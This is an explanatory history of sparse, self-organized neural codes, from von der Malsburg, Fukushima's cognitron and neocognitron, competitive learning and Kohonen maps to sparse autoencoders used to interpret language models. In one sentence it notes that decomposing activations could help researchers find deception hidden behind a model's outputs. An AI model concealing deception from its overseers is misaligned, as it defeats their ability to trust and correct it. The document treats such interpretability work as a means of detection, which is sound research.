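# Self-organizing sparse representations, from the cognitron to sparse autoencoders

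## What a sparse, self-organized code is

A sparse code represents each input by the activity of a few units out of many. A self-organized code develops as a network is exposed to inputs, with no teacher specifying how each unit should respond. From the late 1960s, researchers built artificial networks with both properties, largely to model how an animal's visual system might come to recognize patterns. One of these was the cognitron, built by the Japanese engineer Kunihiko Fukushima. In the 1990s, others recast the idea as a mathematical problem called sparse coding, in which each input, such as a small patch of a photograph, is described as a sum of a few elements from a large learned set. By 2021, researchers were applying the same mathematics to the internal signals of language models to look for parts that people can name. Since then, they have mostly used networks called sparse autoencoders.

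Researchers disagree about how much of the recent work descends from the older work and how much reinvents it. They also disagree about whether a good sparse description of a network will consist of separate, meaningful parts, an expectation that came with the mathematics. Both disputes depend on a few concepts, and a toy network of 100 units is enough to explain most of them.

### Units, weights and activations

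An artificial neural network consists of units, often called neurons. A unit multiplies each of several input numbers by a weight, adds up the products and a constant (the bias), and passes the total through a nonlinear function to produce one output number. Stanford's lecture slides *Simple Neural Networks and Neural Language Models* show a picture of a brain cell, then a diagram of this calculation with the heading "This is not in your brain".

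Suppose a unit has weights 0.5, −1 and 0.3, a bias of −0.2, and a nonlinear function that replaces any negative total with zero. For the inputs 1, 0 and 2, the total is 0.5 + 0 + 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.9, so the output is 0.9. For the inputs 0, 1 and 2, the total is −0.6, so the output is 0. A unit's output for a given input is called its activation. Learning means changing the weights.

A layer is a set of units that receive the same inputs. Their activations, listed in a fixed order, form a vector, so a layer of 100 units gives a list of 100 numbers, or a point in a 100-dimensional space. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents. Sometimes a single unit tracks a feature, but a feature can also correspond to a direction in the space, which is a fixed proportion among many units' activations.

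### Three codes over 100 units

Suppose a network has 100 units, each either on or off, and represents each item with its own pattern. *Sparse coding in the primate cortex* (Földiák, 2002) illustrates the two extremes of such a code with typing. A keyboard uses a local code, with one key per letter. The computer's binary ASCII code is dense, with about half of its elements on for a typical character. In a sparse code, the share of units that are on falls between these extremes.

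A code with 100 units can represent 100 items if one unit is active per item, and 2^100, or about 1.3 × 10^30, if any on-off pattern counts. If exactly five units are active, it can represent "100 choose 5" items, or 75,287,520. This is the number of ways to pick five units in order (100 × 99 × 98 × 97 × 96) divided by the 120 orders in which the same five can be picked. *Properties of Sparse Distributed Representations and their Application to Hierarchical Temporal Memory* (Ahmad and Hawkins, 2015) gives the general formula and another for how much two random patterns overlap.

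| | Local | Sparse | Dense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active units per item | 1 | 5 | about 50 |
| Distinct items | 100 | 75,287,520 | 2^100 |
| Active units that two random items share | none | none in 77% of pairs | about 25 |
| Units to check to recognize an item | 1 | 5 | up to 100 |

Most of the dense code's enormous capacity is of no use. Földiák and Endres (2008) estimate in *Sparse coding* that only about 40 extra binary neurons are needed to give every moment of a lifetime its own pattern. Forty binary neurons have 2^40 possible patterns, or about 1.1 trillion, which is more than 400 for each second of an eighty-year life. The local code has too little capacity, since it can represent only 100 items and each additional item requires another unit.

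Interference comes in two forms. One arises when several items are present at once. A local code can represent any number of them, because each turns on its own unit. In the sparse code, two items turn on at most ten units, which contain 252 different five-unit patterns. Földiák calls the 250 that nobody presented "ghost" items. There are about 75 million possible items, so the chance that a particular absent item looks present is about three in a million. The risk grows quickly with the number of items. With M random items present, a given unit is off with probability (1 − 0.05)^M. An absent item looks present only if all five of its units are on, which happens with probability of roughly (1 − 0.95^M)^5. That is about 1% for ten items and 11% for twenty. The dense code fails with just two items, because together they turn on about 75 units, and every one of the 2^75 subsets of those units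 is a legitimate item.

The other form of interference arises in learning. To link an item to a response, a network strengthens the connections from the item's active units. If two items share units, a change made for one affects the other. This never happens in a local code, but nothing learned about one item carries over to a similar one. In a dense code it happens all the time. In the sparse code, most pairs of items share no units and another 21% share only one, so interference is rare and weak. Eliminating it entirely would sacrifice nearly all of the capacity, because only 20 five-unit patterns fit into 100 units without overlap. *Effects of stochastic coding on olfactory discrimination in flies and mice* (2023) gives the same number for smells that each activate 5% of a fly's cells.

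A sparse code is easy to read. One further unit can recognize a pattern of five active units if it has a weight of 1 from each of them and a bias of −4, since its total rises above zero only when all five are on. A single unit often can't read a dense code. For example, no choice of weights makes a unit fire only when exactly one of two others is on, because if each alone pushes the total above the threshold, both together do too. Reading such a code takes more layers and slower learning.

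The literature is divided on how well sparse codes tolerate damage. Földiák rates their fault tolerance as high, whereas *Network architecture underlying maximal separation of neuronal representations*, a 2013 paper, describes them as extremely sensitive to the loss of neurons. The toy network suggests why both views are defensible. If four of an item's five units are enough to activate the reading unit (a bias of −3), the item survives the loss of one, and a random other pattern activates the reading unit by mistake in about one in 158,000 cases. If three are enough, mistakes rise to about one in 1,700. Tolerance therefore depends on how many of the possible patterns are in use and on how many units each item has, and an item with only one unit has no tolerance.

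Counting patterns leaves out what the units stand for, which Földiák considers the more important question. If five-unit patterns were assigned at random, a cherry and a red apple would probably share no units, and the code would identify only which item was present. If the units instead stood for properties such as red, round, small, shiny and edible, the cherry and the apple would share most of their units, and whatever the network had learned about one would partly apply to the other. Both codes are equally sparse, so sparsity alone is not enough to produce the second kind, which is what people hope for when they look for nameable parts inside a network.

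Sparsity has two senses. Graham, in *What Sparseness Means for Brains, AI, and Learning*, separates population sparseness (few units are on for any one input) from lifetime sparseness (each unit is on for few inputs). A code can be sparse in one sense but not the other. If all 100 units switch on together for only 5% of inputs, each unit is rarely active, but the pattern for those inputs is completely dense. Graham also stresses that a code is sparse only for some set of inputs. People see natural scenes very well, but cannot tell when one square of random visual noise is a copy of another rotated by 90 degrees.

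### How a code can form without a teacher

Hebbian learning is named after the Canadian psychologist Donald Hebb, who proposed in 1949 that when one nerve cell repeatedly helps to fire another, the connection between them grows stronger. Science News gives the popular shorthand as "fire together, wire together". In an artificial network, the simplest version of the rule adds to each weight a small constant times the input times the output. For example, a unit might have three inputs, each with a weight of 0.5. If the first two inputs are repeatedly 1 while the third is 0, the output is at first 1.0, and with a constant of 0.1 the first two weights rise to 0.6. The next time, the output is 1.2 and they rise to 0.72, while the third weight stays at 0.5. The first two weights would keep growing without limit, so practical versions of the rule constrain them, for instance by scaling all the weights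 back to their original sum of 1.5. That gives 0.56, 0.56 and 0.39, and the unit has begun to specialize in the pair of inputs that occur together.

Lateral inhibition is the suppression of a unit by other active units in the same layer. In *Inhibition in the Eye of Limulus*, Hartline, Wagner and Ratliff (1956) studied it in the horseshoe crab, whose eye consists of many separate receptors. They found that light on neighbouring receptors lowered a receptor's rate of firing, that closer neighbours lowered it more, and that cutting the connections between receptors abolished the effect. This inhibition sharpened contrast. In a simplified version, each receptor's output is its own light level minus 0.2 times the level of each of its two neighbours. If a long row of receptors has light levels of 10 on the left and 20 on the right, the outputs are …6, 6, 4, 14, 12, 12…. The two sides differ by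 10 at the border but only by 6 away from it.

Stronger inhibition can silence weaker units as well as increase the contrast between them and stronger ones. Suppose two units receive excitation of 1.0 and 0.8, and each subtracts 0.9 times the other's activation. The weaker unit falls below zero and becomes inactive, so it stops inhibiting the stronger one. The code is now sparse because only one unit remains active.

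Together, the two mechanisms can produce selective units without outside direction. Suppose an eye with four pixels sees only two patterns, the left two pixels lit or the right two. Unit A starts with weights of 0.6, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4, and unit B has the same weights in reverse. The left pattern gives A an excitation of 1.1 and B 0.9. Inhibition silences B, so only A's weights change, and they move toward the left pattern. The right pattern does the same for B. After enough repetitions, A responds to the left pattern and B to the right, although nobody assigned them those roles. This is self-organization. The result depends on the starting weights. If A had begun with the larger response to both patterns, B would have learned nothing. Földiák's 1990 network partly guarded against this problem. Each unit had a threshold that adjusted itself to keep activity low, and units that were often active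 together came to inhibit each other more. In simulations, the network formed a sparse code with little loss of information, and familiar patterns came to activate fewer units than new ones.

### Forming a code and decomposing one

In all of these examples, the network forms a sparse code of the world as it learns. Its own units become selective, so an observer can look at them directly to learn what the network represents.

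Decomposition starts from a network already trained for another purpose, usually without regard to sparsity, whose activations are dense. A researcher records many of its activation vectors, then runs a second procedure that searches for a large set of vectors, called a dictionary, such that a weighted sum of a few of its members, called atoms, approximates each recorded vector. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write this as h ≈ Dz, where h is the activation vector, D is the dictionary, and z is the list of weights, nearly all of them zero. They point out that z is sparse but h need not be.

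Suppose a layer has two units, with activations of 3 and 4, and the dictionary has three atoms: (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The activation vector (3, 4) is exactly 3 times the first atom plus 4 times the second, but it is also 5 times the third. A sparse method picks the second description because it uses fewer atoms. That choice is not evidence that the network uses the direction (0.6, 0.8). Beyeler, Rounds and colleagues (2019) also warn, in *Neural correlates of sparse coding and dimensionality reduction*, that sparse activity in a brain area does not show that the area implements a sparse-coding scheme.

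There is some reason to expect trained networks to add features together as the formula requires. In *From superposition to sparse codes*, Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) gave an image-recognition network a picture of an elephant, a picture of a pink ball, and a picture of both. The activation vector for the joint picture was close to the sum of the other two. The pattern held across ten further examples, but not for the raw pixels. This is a modest test, but it shows the kind of addition that sparse coding would have to undo. Some researchers avoid the second step by training a model under a constraint that makes its own units sparse, which brings them back to the first task.

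A language model takes in text and predicts how it continues. It splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, often of several thousand numbers. Each layer computes something from these vectors and adds the result to them, so the vector for "bank" can come to reflect whether the earlier words were about money or a river. These vectors and the outputs of the units inside each layer are the model's activations. Anyone with access to the model can print them, but the numbers are hard to interpret because a single unit often responds to several seemingly unrelated things. One proposed reason is that the model represents more features than it has dimensions, along overlapping directions; Barez and colleagues regard this as a hypothesis not yet established for large language models. If researchers could decompose each vector into a short list of named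 features, they could examine how a model reaches an answer and look for deception that its outputs conceal. Behavioural tests can show that a model has a capability, but not that it lacks one. *Towards monosemanticity*, a 2023 paper from the AI company Anthropic, decomposed a layer of 512 units in a small language model into more than 4,000 features.

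## Learning by competition: the cognitron and its relatives, 1969–1987

Around 1970, nobody knew how to train the middle layers of a network. The best-known learning machine, the perceptron of the American psychologist Frank Rosenblatt, had three layers of units, but only the connections between the last two could change. A teacher could specify which output units should be on for a picture of an A, but not what a middle unit should do, because that depended on how the later layers used its signal. Backpropagation, which works out a correction for every middle unit from the errors at the output, became widely known only in 1986. Until then, competition offered a way around the problem, since units that compete can become selective without a teacher.

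The British neuroscientist David Marr had sorted the existing proposals for how connections between brain cells change into three types. Fukushima (1975), in *Cognitron*, objected to each. In one, connections start out effective and lose their effect if the receiving cell fires without them, so one bad stimulus would do permanent damage. In another, a connection starts weak and grows whenever both of its cells fire, but nobody had shown that this could organize several layers in a row. The third adds a control signal that determines when connections grow. In Marr's 1969 theory of the cerebellum, a part of the brain involved in movement, a special input fibre carries this signal. Fukushima objected that a network with many layers would need separate instructions for every cell in the middle layers, and he found it hard to imagine anything in the brain that could supply them.

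### Von der Malsburg's orientation-selective cells

In the 1960s the physiologists David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found cells in the visual cortex of cats and monkeys that respond to bars of light at a particular angle. Neighbouring cells tend to prefer similar angles. The only published explanation was that genes specify the wiring. In *Self-Organization of Orientation Sensitive Cells in the Striate Cortex*, von der Malsburg (1973) objected that this would take an immense amount of genetic information. The explanation also fitted poorly with experiments in which early visual experience changed what kittens' cells responded to.

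His alternative was a simulated sheet of 338 cells, half excitatory and half inhibitory, with a "retina" of 19 input fibres. Every fibre connected to every excitatory cell with a random weight. An active cell excited its immediate neighbours and, through the inhibitory cells, suppressed cells slightly further away. The inputs were nine bars at different angles, each lighting seven fibres. After each bar, the weights from active fibres to firing cells grew, and the program scaled each cell's incoming weights back to a constant sum.

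Rosenblatt had already discovered why the last step matters. In the 1950s he let a perceptron sort patterns into two classes by itself, strengthening whatever response it gave. Whichever class started with more patterns kept gaining weight until it contained all of them. He fixed this by shrinking all the weights a little before each increase.

Von der Malsburg counted how many of the 169 excitatory cells responded to one continuous range of angles:

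| Response of the cell | Before learning | After 20 rounds | After 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| One range of angles | 87 | 118 | 147 |
| Several separate ranges | 70 | 8 | 1 |
| None | 12 | 43 | 21 |

Just over half of the cells were selective before any learning, because of chance wiring and the interactions within the sheet. Learning sharpened and extended this selectivity. After 100 rounds, only eight cells responded to a single bar, and cells most commonly responded to three neighbouring bars.

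The bottom row records an early case of dead units, which never become active and so never learn. Their number more than tripled in the first 20 rounds, then fell by half. Von der Malsburg followed one cell that was silent through round 20. Later its neighbours occasionally excited it enough to fire, its weights began to change, and by round 100 it was sharply selective.

The model contained no information about where each fibre sat on the retina, so only an observer could see that the stimuli were bars. In the model, two stimuli were related only by the fibres they had in common. The same is true of most of the networks that followed.

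### The cognitron's learning rule

Fukushima, who worked in the research laboratories of the Japanese broadcaster NHK, wanted a rule that would organize several layers. Neighbouring cells receive nearly the same inputs, so if every active cell learns, they all end up with nearly the same connections. He therefore let only the strongest cells learn. A connection from cell x to cell y grows if x fires and no cell in the vicinity of y fires more strongly than y. In his simulation the vicinity was a diamond of 13 cells.

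All the modifiable weights start at zero, so at first no cell can fire or win the competition. Fukushima therefore added an exception that makes all the cells in a vicinity strengthen their connections slightly if every one of them is silent. Because each cell draws on a slightly different patch of the previous layer, small differences appear, and the competition then magnifies them. Competition also lets the network repair itself. If a cell that responds to some pattern is damaged, the next strongest cell nearby starts to win for that pattern. As a possible biological basis, Fukushima imagined a glial cell, a supporting cell in the brain, that supplies a limited nutrient to the most active cell within its reach.

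Weights in the cognitron only ever grow. Von der Malsburg prevented runaway growth by rescaling, whereas Fukushima did it through the way a cell computes its output. If e is the total excitation a cell receives and h the total inhibition, the output is

w = max(0, (e − h)/(1 + h)).

This is called shunting inhibition, because inhibition divides the excitation as well as subtracting from it. When h is small, the output is close to e − h. When both are large, it is close to e/h − 1, which depends only on their ratio. With e = 2 and h = 1, the output is 0.5. If learning multiplies both by 100, the output is 0.99, whereas plain subtraction would give 100.

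The inhibition comes from a companion cell that measures the average activity of the inputs. A learning cell strengthens its connections from both the active inputs and this companion, and the balance between the two determines how selective the cell becomes. Fukushima used a rate of 2 for cells that learn while silent and 16 for cells that win while firing. For a firing cell, he set the growth of inhibition so that learning a pattern would increase the excitation from that pattern exactly twice as much as the inhibition. The ratio of excitation to inhibition, e/h, therefore approaches 2 and the output approaches 1.

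Suppose a cell has eight equivalent inputs and receives a pattern in which two are active. The table shows how its weights change over one round of silent learning and two wins. The last column shows the cell's response to a different pattern that shares one of the two active inputs.

| | Weight from each active input | Inhibitory weight | Response to its pattern | Response to the similar pattern |
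|---|---|---|---|---|
| After learning while silent | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| After one win | 2.25 | 8.5 | 0.76 | 0.04 |
| After two wins | 4.25 | 16.5 | 0.85 | 0.02 |

While the cell is silent, it gains little inhibition and responds to any roughly similar pattern. Once it starts to win, inhibition catches up and its response to similar patterns fades. Fukushima explained that if silent cells gained inhibition at the same relative rate as winners, a series of unrelated patterns could leave a cell with more inhibition than excitation from every input. The cell would then never respond to anything, and the network would stop organizing itself.

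### Why the cognitron needed lateral inhibition

Fukushima illustrated a weakness of the rule with Mount Fuji. If the activity in a layer forms one broad hill, every cell on the slopes has a more active neighbour uphill, so only the cell at the summit learns.

Lateral inhibition silences cells on an even slope of activity, which can let smaller peaks nearby learn. Suppose a row of cells has activities of 4, 6, 8, 10, 8, 7, 4, 2 and 0, and a cell learns only if it is more active than the cells on either side. Only the cell at 10 can learn. If each cell also receives inhibition equal to the average of its own activity and its two neighbours', a cell on an even slope has an output of zero, because its activity equals that average. Only the cells at 10 and 7 exceed their local averages. The cell at 8 between them is silenced, so the cell at 7 is now more active than both its neighbours and learns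 too.

In the brain, such inhibition would act back and forth among the cells until their activity settled. To save computing time, Fukushima replaced this process with a single forward calculation over a 7-by-7 area, using the same shunting formula. The output of a layer was therefore sparse, with the winning cells scattered across the sheet.

### What the cognitron learned

The simulated network had an input layer and three further layers, each with 12 by 12 excitatory cells and the same number of inhibitory cells. A cell could receive connections from a 5-by-5 area of the layer before it. Fukushima presented simple figures of the digits 0 to 4 in turn, and after 20 cycles most cells in the last layer responded to only one digit.

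To see what the cells had learned, he used a method he called reverse reproduction. He started from one active cell, or from a whole layer's pattern of activity, and calculated what would happen if signals could travel backwards through the connections. Each earlier cell used the usual output formula to combine the excitation and inhibition it received, and the result was an image on the input layer. The method recovered only the lower right part of a 4 from a cell in the first trained layer, but the whole digit from a cell in the last layer.

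He also repeated the training and, after every cycle, applied the method to a last-layer cell that would end up responding to the 2. Nothing appeared for the first three cycles. Between the fourth and the sixth, a very faint image appeared that mixed parts of the 2 with parts of the 0 and the 1. From the seventh cycle it increasingly resembled a 2, and after the fifteenth it stopped changing. This is direct evidence that the cell's selectivity was absent at the start and came from the competition. It is weaker evidence of how the cell would respond to other figures, since Fukushima tested the network on the five figures he had trained it on.

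When the network was trained instead on the letters X, Y, T and Z, which share many strokes, many last-layer cells responded to more than one letter. Some responded to both X and Y, but none to both X and T, which have little in common. Reverse reproduction from a cell that responded to X, Y and Z gave just the line that all three contain. The cell responds to one definite feature, although a list of the letters that activate it makes it look unselective. The T could be reproduced perfectly from the activity of the whole last layer, but not from any single cell.

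Fukushima had hoped for this kind of shared representation. He had considered enlarging the input areas of cells in deeper layers until each cell received input from the entire image. But the input areas would then overlap so much that competition would have to extend across almost the whole layer, leaving only one or a few cells firing. He argued against this because he supposed that in the brain many cells fire for one stimulus, and the configuration of their firing corresponds to a "concept". The physiologist Horace Barlow had given single cells a much larger role in 1972. Fukushima also argued that if only one cell in a layer was active, the next layer would receive almost no input. He instead kept the input areas small and split each cell's output into two branches, one going straight ahead and the other to a randomly displaced position. Information from the whole image could then reach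 a single cell while many others remained active. He accepted that one firing cell per stimulus might suit some applications.

### The neocognitron: one feature at every position

The cognitron responded to a digit moved sideways as a new pattern. *Neocognitron* (Fukushima, 1980) solved this by arranging the cells of each layer in planes. All cells in a plane have the same set of incoming weights, each shifted to its own position, so the plane detects one feature anywhere in the image. Cells from different planes compete at each location. If a plane has several winners, all its cells copy the weight changes of the strongest one. This selection also prevents two planes from learning the same feature.

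A layer with fixed connections follows each layer of such cells. Its cells respond if any of a small group of cells in one plane is strongly active, so a feature can move a little without changing the response. With three such stages, the final cells responded to a pattern regardless of its position. Fukushima presented the digits 0 to 4 at random positions, 20 times each. By the end, each digit activated exactly one cell in the last layer, and that cell responded to no other digit. The network also recognized digits that were distorted, noisy or of a different size. The cognitron had not been tested on such examples.

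The neocognitron's last layer thus used the one-cell-per-stimulus code that Fukushima had avoided in 1975. He pointed to cells in monkeys that respond to specific shapes wherever they appear, and suggested that they might be "grandmother cells", a nickname for cells devoted to a single object or person. With all ten digits, the network worked only if he carefully tuned its parameters and the order in which the digits were presented. He blamed the small number of planes, 24 per layer, which he could not increase because his computer lacked the memory. Convolutional networks, which came to dominate image recognition in the 2010s, kept the shared weights but trained them on labeled examples.

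### Competitive learning in its simplest form

By the mid-1980s several such models existed, each with its own complications. David Rumelhart and David Zipser, at the University of California, San Diego, reduced them to a minimal version in 1985, which they called competitive learning. Units form clusters. Within a cluster, the unit with the largest weighted sum of inputs outputs 1, the others output 0, and only the winner learns. Each unit's weights add up to 1. A winner gives up a fraction g of every weight and divides what it has freed equally among the inputs that are on. If x is 1 for an active input and 0 for an inactive one, and n inputs are active, the change in a weight w is

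Δw = g(x/n − w).

Rumelhart and Zipser credited this way of redistributing weight to von der Malsburg.

Suppose a unit with four weights of 0.25 and a learning rate of 0.2 wins for the input 1100. It loses a fifth of each weight, leaving 0.20 everywhere, and the two active inputs share the freed 0.20 equally. The new weights are 0.30, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.20. The unit's response to 1100 rises from 0.5 to 0.6, and the next win will raise it to 0.68. If 1100 is the only input, the weights approach 0.5, 0.5, 0 and 0. If the unit wins for several patterns with the same number of active inputs, each weight becomes proportional to how often its input is on when the unit wins, so the weights represent an average of those patterns.

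What a unit comes to represent depends on how many units compete. Rumelhart and Zipser presented the letter pairs AA, AB, BA and BB as patterns of dots. In a cluster of two units, each learned to detect one letter in one position. For example, one unit detected A in the first position and the other detected B there. In a cluster of four, each unit responded to one complete pair, or "word", which is also a correct way to divide the same inputs.

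Competitive learning also groups patterns only by the inputs they share. On a 6-by-6 grid, two horizontal lines have no dots in common, but every horizontal line shares a dot with every vertical one. When Rumelhart and Zipser trained clusters of two units on such lines, a typical unit responded to three horizontals and three verticals. This grouping reflected real structure in the data but did not distinguish horizontal from vertical lines. They got the network to separate the two only by adding to the input a second pattern that always accompanied lines of one kind, and by using more units and another layer.

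### Units that never win

Because losing units don't learn, a unit can lose forever. Suppose unit A has weights of 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.1, unit B has weights of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.7, and the data consist of the patterns 1100, 1010 and 0110. The fourth input is never on, so most of B's weight has no effect. B's response is always 0.2, while A's starts at 0.6 and stays well above 0.2. B is therefore dead, and A has to represent all three patterns. Rumelhart and Zipser encountered this problem with letters, which leave much of a grid blank. Sparse autoencoders later had the same problem, and researchers responded by restarting dead units with new weights.

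One of the two remedies Rumelhart and Zipser tried was leaky learning, in which losers also learn, but at a much lower rate. With a rate of 0.02 for losers, B's useless weight falls from 0.7 to 0.686 after one presentation and keeps falling. B drifts toward the average of the three patterns, with about a third of its weight on each of the first three inputs. Because A learns faster, it always leans toward the most recently presented patterns, so B eventually wins for one that has not been presented for a while. DeSieno pointed out in *Adding a Conscience to Competitive Learning* that pulling every unit toward every input distorts the final categories toward the average of all the inputs.

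Their other remedy gave each unit a threshold that rises when it wins and falls when it loses. Földiák later used similar self-adjusting thresholds to keep activity low. DeSieno, an engineer at the San Diego company HNC, acknowledged the remedy as the origin of his own method, which keeps a running estimate of the share of competitions each unit wins. A unit that wins more than its fair share, 1/N for N units, gets a handicap, which DeSieno called a conscience, and a unit that wins less gets a bonus. The size of either is a constant times the difference between the unit's share and 1/N. The adjustment applies only when the network decides which unit will learn, and the output still comes from the unit closest to the input.

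For example, let two units have squared distances of 0.1 and 0.5 from a typical input, with the constant set to 1. The nearer unit wins until its share of wins exceeds 70%. At 70%, its handicap and the other unit's bonus are both 0.2, so both units have an adjusted distance of 0.3. If the share rises any further, the more distant unit wins and learns. Learning moves it closer to the data, and it can then win without the bonus.

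DeSieno tested this on 15 units and a stream of single numbers between 0 and 1, most of them close to 0. Under plain competition, the units were still badly distributed after 32,000 presentations, but with a conscience they had nearly equal shares of the inputs after 3,200. In a harder test, the data had a gap between 0.2 and 0.4, and all the units started above it. The gap caused no difficulty when the units had a conscience, but without one, only a single unit crossed it, and that unit then won every input below 0.2.

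These results show that the method keeps units in use. Whether equal use is desirable depends on the data. If one kind of input makes up half of the data, about half of the units will each respond to part of it, while several rare kinds may have to share one unit. DeSieno wanted equal shares because they make the most efficient code when only one unit can be on, but they do not guarantee that each unit stands for something a person would recognize as one thing.

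### Maps

Neighbourhood updates also revive losing units, by letting the winner's neighbours learn with it. This is the central idea of the self-organizing map, which the Finnish engineer Teuvo Kohonen introduced in 1982. The units have fixed places in a row or a sheet. The winner and all units within a certain distance of it in this layout move their weights toward the input, and the distance shrinks as training goes on. Suppose three units in a row have single weights of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.1, and the input is 0.8. The middle unit wins because its weight is closest to the input. If all three move halfway to the input, their weights become 0.65, 0.85 and 0.45. The third unit was far from the data and might never have won, but it is now much closer.

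Neighbours that learn together become similar, so a unit's position on the sheet becomes meaningful. The same happened in von der Malsburg's network because its cells excited their neighbours. Kohonen's rule produced the same kind of order without simulating that excitation. In the other networks in this section that lack such a rule, a unit's position among its competitors has no meaning.

In the mid-1990s, Choe, Sirosh and Miikkulainen put real lateral connections back into a self-organizing map in *Laterally Interconnected Self-Organizing Maps in Hand-Written Digit Recognition*. Units that were often active together learned to inhibit each other, which made the pattern of activity sparser. They then trained a simple perceptron to read digits from the map. It classified 88.1% of new examples correctly, compared with 84.1% using an ordinary map and 72.3% using the raw images. At first, the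 activity had to settle over several steps before it was easy to read. This mattered less as training continued, because the forward connections learned to produce nearly the settled pattern immediately.

### Categories that drift

A unit that keeps learning can also lose what it has learned. The unit whose weights had reached 0.5, 0.5, 0 and 0 responds to 1100 with the maximum of 1. Suppose the network now sees 0110 ten times, then 0011 ten times, and no other unit responds more strongly. At a learning rate of 0.2, the unit's weights move toward each new pattern, and its response to 1100 falls to 0.55 after the first ten presentations and to 0.06 after the next ten. The unit now represents the opposite end of the input, but this change can't be detected from its output because it still wins regularly.

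Grossberg (1976) had analysed a very similar network in *Adaptive pattern classification and universal recoding*. He proved that its categories become perfectly stable if the patterns are sparse enough or the units numerous enough, and that otherwise they may keep changing. Rumelhart and Zipser knew of this result, but most of their experiments had far more patterns than units, so they relied on well-separated groups of inputs to keep the categories fairly steady. Grossberg (1987) replied in *Competitive Learning* that he had already shown the models they described to be unstable over time.

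His solution, adaptive resonance theory, adds connections that run from the winning unit back toward the input. They carry a template of what the unit has learned, which the network compares with the current pattern before changing any weights. If the match is good enough, the unit learns; otherwise the network silences it and tries another. In the example, the template 1100 covers only one of the two active inputs in 0110, a match of 0.5. If the required match, called the vigilance, is 0.8, the network assigns the pattern to an unused unit and leaves the old category unchanged.

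Once every unit is in use, the network still protects its old categories but cannot learn a pattern that matches none of them well enough. The number of categories also depends on the vigilance, which the researcher chooses. A stricter setting divides the same inputs into more and narrower categories.

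## One cell or a pattern of cells per concept: the dispute of 1972–1990

Competition could produce selective units without a teacher, but it did not settle how many units should represent one concept. In 1975 Fukushima supposed that a concept corresponds to a pattern of many firing cells, whereas Barlow thought a few highly selective cells were enough. In 1986 Geoffrey Hinton, James McClelland and David Rumelhart argued for patterns in which every unit helps to represent many things. They differed from Barlow partly because he wanted a code that uses few nerve impulses, while Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart wanted one that uses few units.

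### Barlow's economy of impulses

In *Possible Principles Underlying the Transformations of Sensory Messages*, Barlow (1961) proposed that the relays along sensory pathways recode messages to reduce redundancy, with little loss of information. Redundancy is the fraction of a channel's capacity that a message leaves unused. If a fibre can only fire or stay silent in each short interval, and the number of fibres is fixed, a relay can reduce redundancy only by using fewer impulses on average. The most common inputs should therefore produce the fewest impulses.

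Barlow's example has two input fibres, A and B, and two output fibres, X and Y. B rarely fires without A. With invented frequencies, a code that follows his rule looks like this:

| Input | Times in 100 moments | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Neither fires | 80 | Neither fires |
| A and B | 12 | X |
| A alone | 7 | Y |
| B alone | 1 | X and Y |

The code reduces 32 impulses to 21 and loses no information, because each combination of inputs still has its own output. X repeats B, but Y fires whenever A and B differ, which neither input shows alone. Barlow predicted that relays would produce complex features of this kind, though the calculation does not guarantee that people would have names for them.

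Adding fibres reduces the number of impulses needed. Ten fibres can distinguish 1,024 equally likely situations with five impulses on average, whereas 1,024 fibres can do it with only one. The sensory cortex has far more cells than incoming fibres, so Barlow speculated that at the highest level very few cells, perhaps only one, represent everything an animal perceives at a given moment. He admitted that this seems at first "a monstrous suggestion", but compared it to writing, in which a skilled writer can evoke a complex scene with a few words a second from a vocabulary of about 10,000. A million cells that together fire ten impulses a second should be able to do as much, with each cell firing about once a day.

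Barlow's 1972 article *Single Units and Sensation* turned the speculation into five "dogmas". The first, which Information Philosopher's *Horace Barlow* reproduces, is that understanding nervous function requires looking at interactions between cells. Another is that the sensory system represents a stimulus as completely as possible with as few active neurons as possible. A third is that perception corresponds to the activity of a few high-level neurons, each of which stands for a pattern of events about as complex as the meaning of a word.

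### Cardinals and grandmothers

This proposal is easily confused with the grandmother cell. *Genealogy of the "Grandmother Cell"* (Gross, 2002) traces the term to a story that Jerome Lettvin told his students at MIT in the late 1960s. In the story, a neurosurgeon finds some 18,000 neurons that respond only to a mother, and destroys them in the mother-obsessed hero of Philip Roth's novel *Portnoy's Complaint*. The patient still understands what a mother is but can no longer conceive of his own. The surgeon then moves on to grandmother cells. The Polish neurophysiologist Jerzy Konorski had already made a serious proposal of the same kind in 1967, with "gnostic" neurons for faces, hands and other categories.

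As the 18,000 neurons suggest, the idea allows many cells per concept, provided that all the cells for one grandmother respond to the same thing, so that any of them could represent her alone. Barlow rejected this, arguing that a single cell cannot represent the many aspects of what a person sees. He proposed that several cells represent them together, and he called these cardinal cells. The name plays on the "pontifical cell" that William James had imagined in 1890 as the seat of consciousness, since cardinals rank below popes and are more numerous. On Barlow's view, the sight of a smiling grandmother might activate one cell for her face and another for the smile, and the second would also fire for other smiling people.

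Gross and his colleagues had found neurons in monkeys that respond selectively to faces and hands, which many later took as evidence for grandmother cells. But even the most selective face cells usually respond to several other faces too, though more weakly. Gross therefore thought a specialized group of such cells might represent each face, an idea closer to Barlow's cardinals. Researchers later found more selective cells in the human medial temporal lobe, a region important for memory. Quian Quiroga, in *Gnostic cells in the 21st century*, calls them concept cells and discusses whether they fit Konorski's idea.

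### The case for distributed patterns

In *Distributed Representations* (1986), Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart argued for connectionism, the movement to model the mind with networks of simple units. A distributed representation uses a pattern of activity over many units to represent each entity, and each unit takes part in many patterns, whereas a local representation uses one unit per entity.

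One of their arguments was efficiency. A unit that is on half the time conveys one bit per moment, the maximum for an on-off unit, while a unit that is on 1% of the time conveys only 0.08 bits. Per impulse, however, the first unit conveys 2 bits and the second about 8. Barlow's calculation and theirs are therefore compatible, and the better code depends on whether units or impulses are scarcer.

Their other main argument was about generalization. Someone who learns that chimpanzees like onions will probably think it more likely that gorillas do too. Suppose each ape activates four units, two that all apes share and two of its own, and that the weights from these units to a "likes onions" unit start at zero. After each lesson, the network corrects its error by changing the weights from the four active units equally. The first lesson, about chimpanzees, raises each of their four weights to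 0.25. Gorillas share two of these units, so the response to gorillas rises to 0.5 although the network has had no lesson about them.

| After the lesson that | Response to chimpanzee | Response to gorilla |
|---|---|---|
| chimpanzees like onions | 1 | 0.5 |
| gibbons do not | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| orangutans do not | 0.625 | 0.125 |

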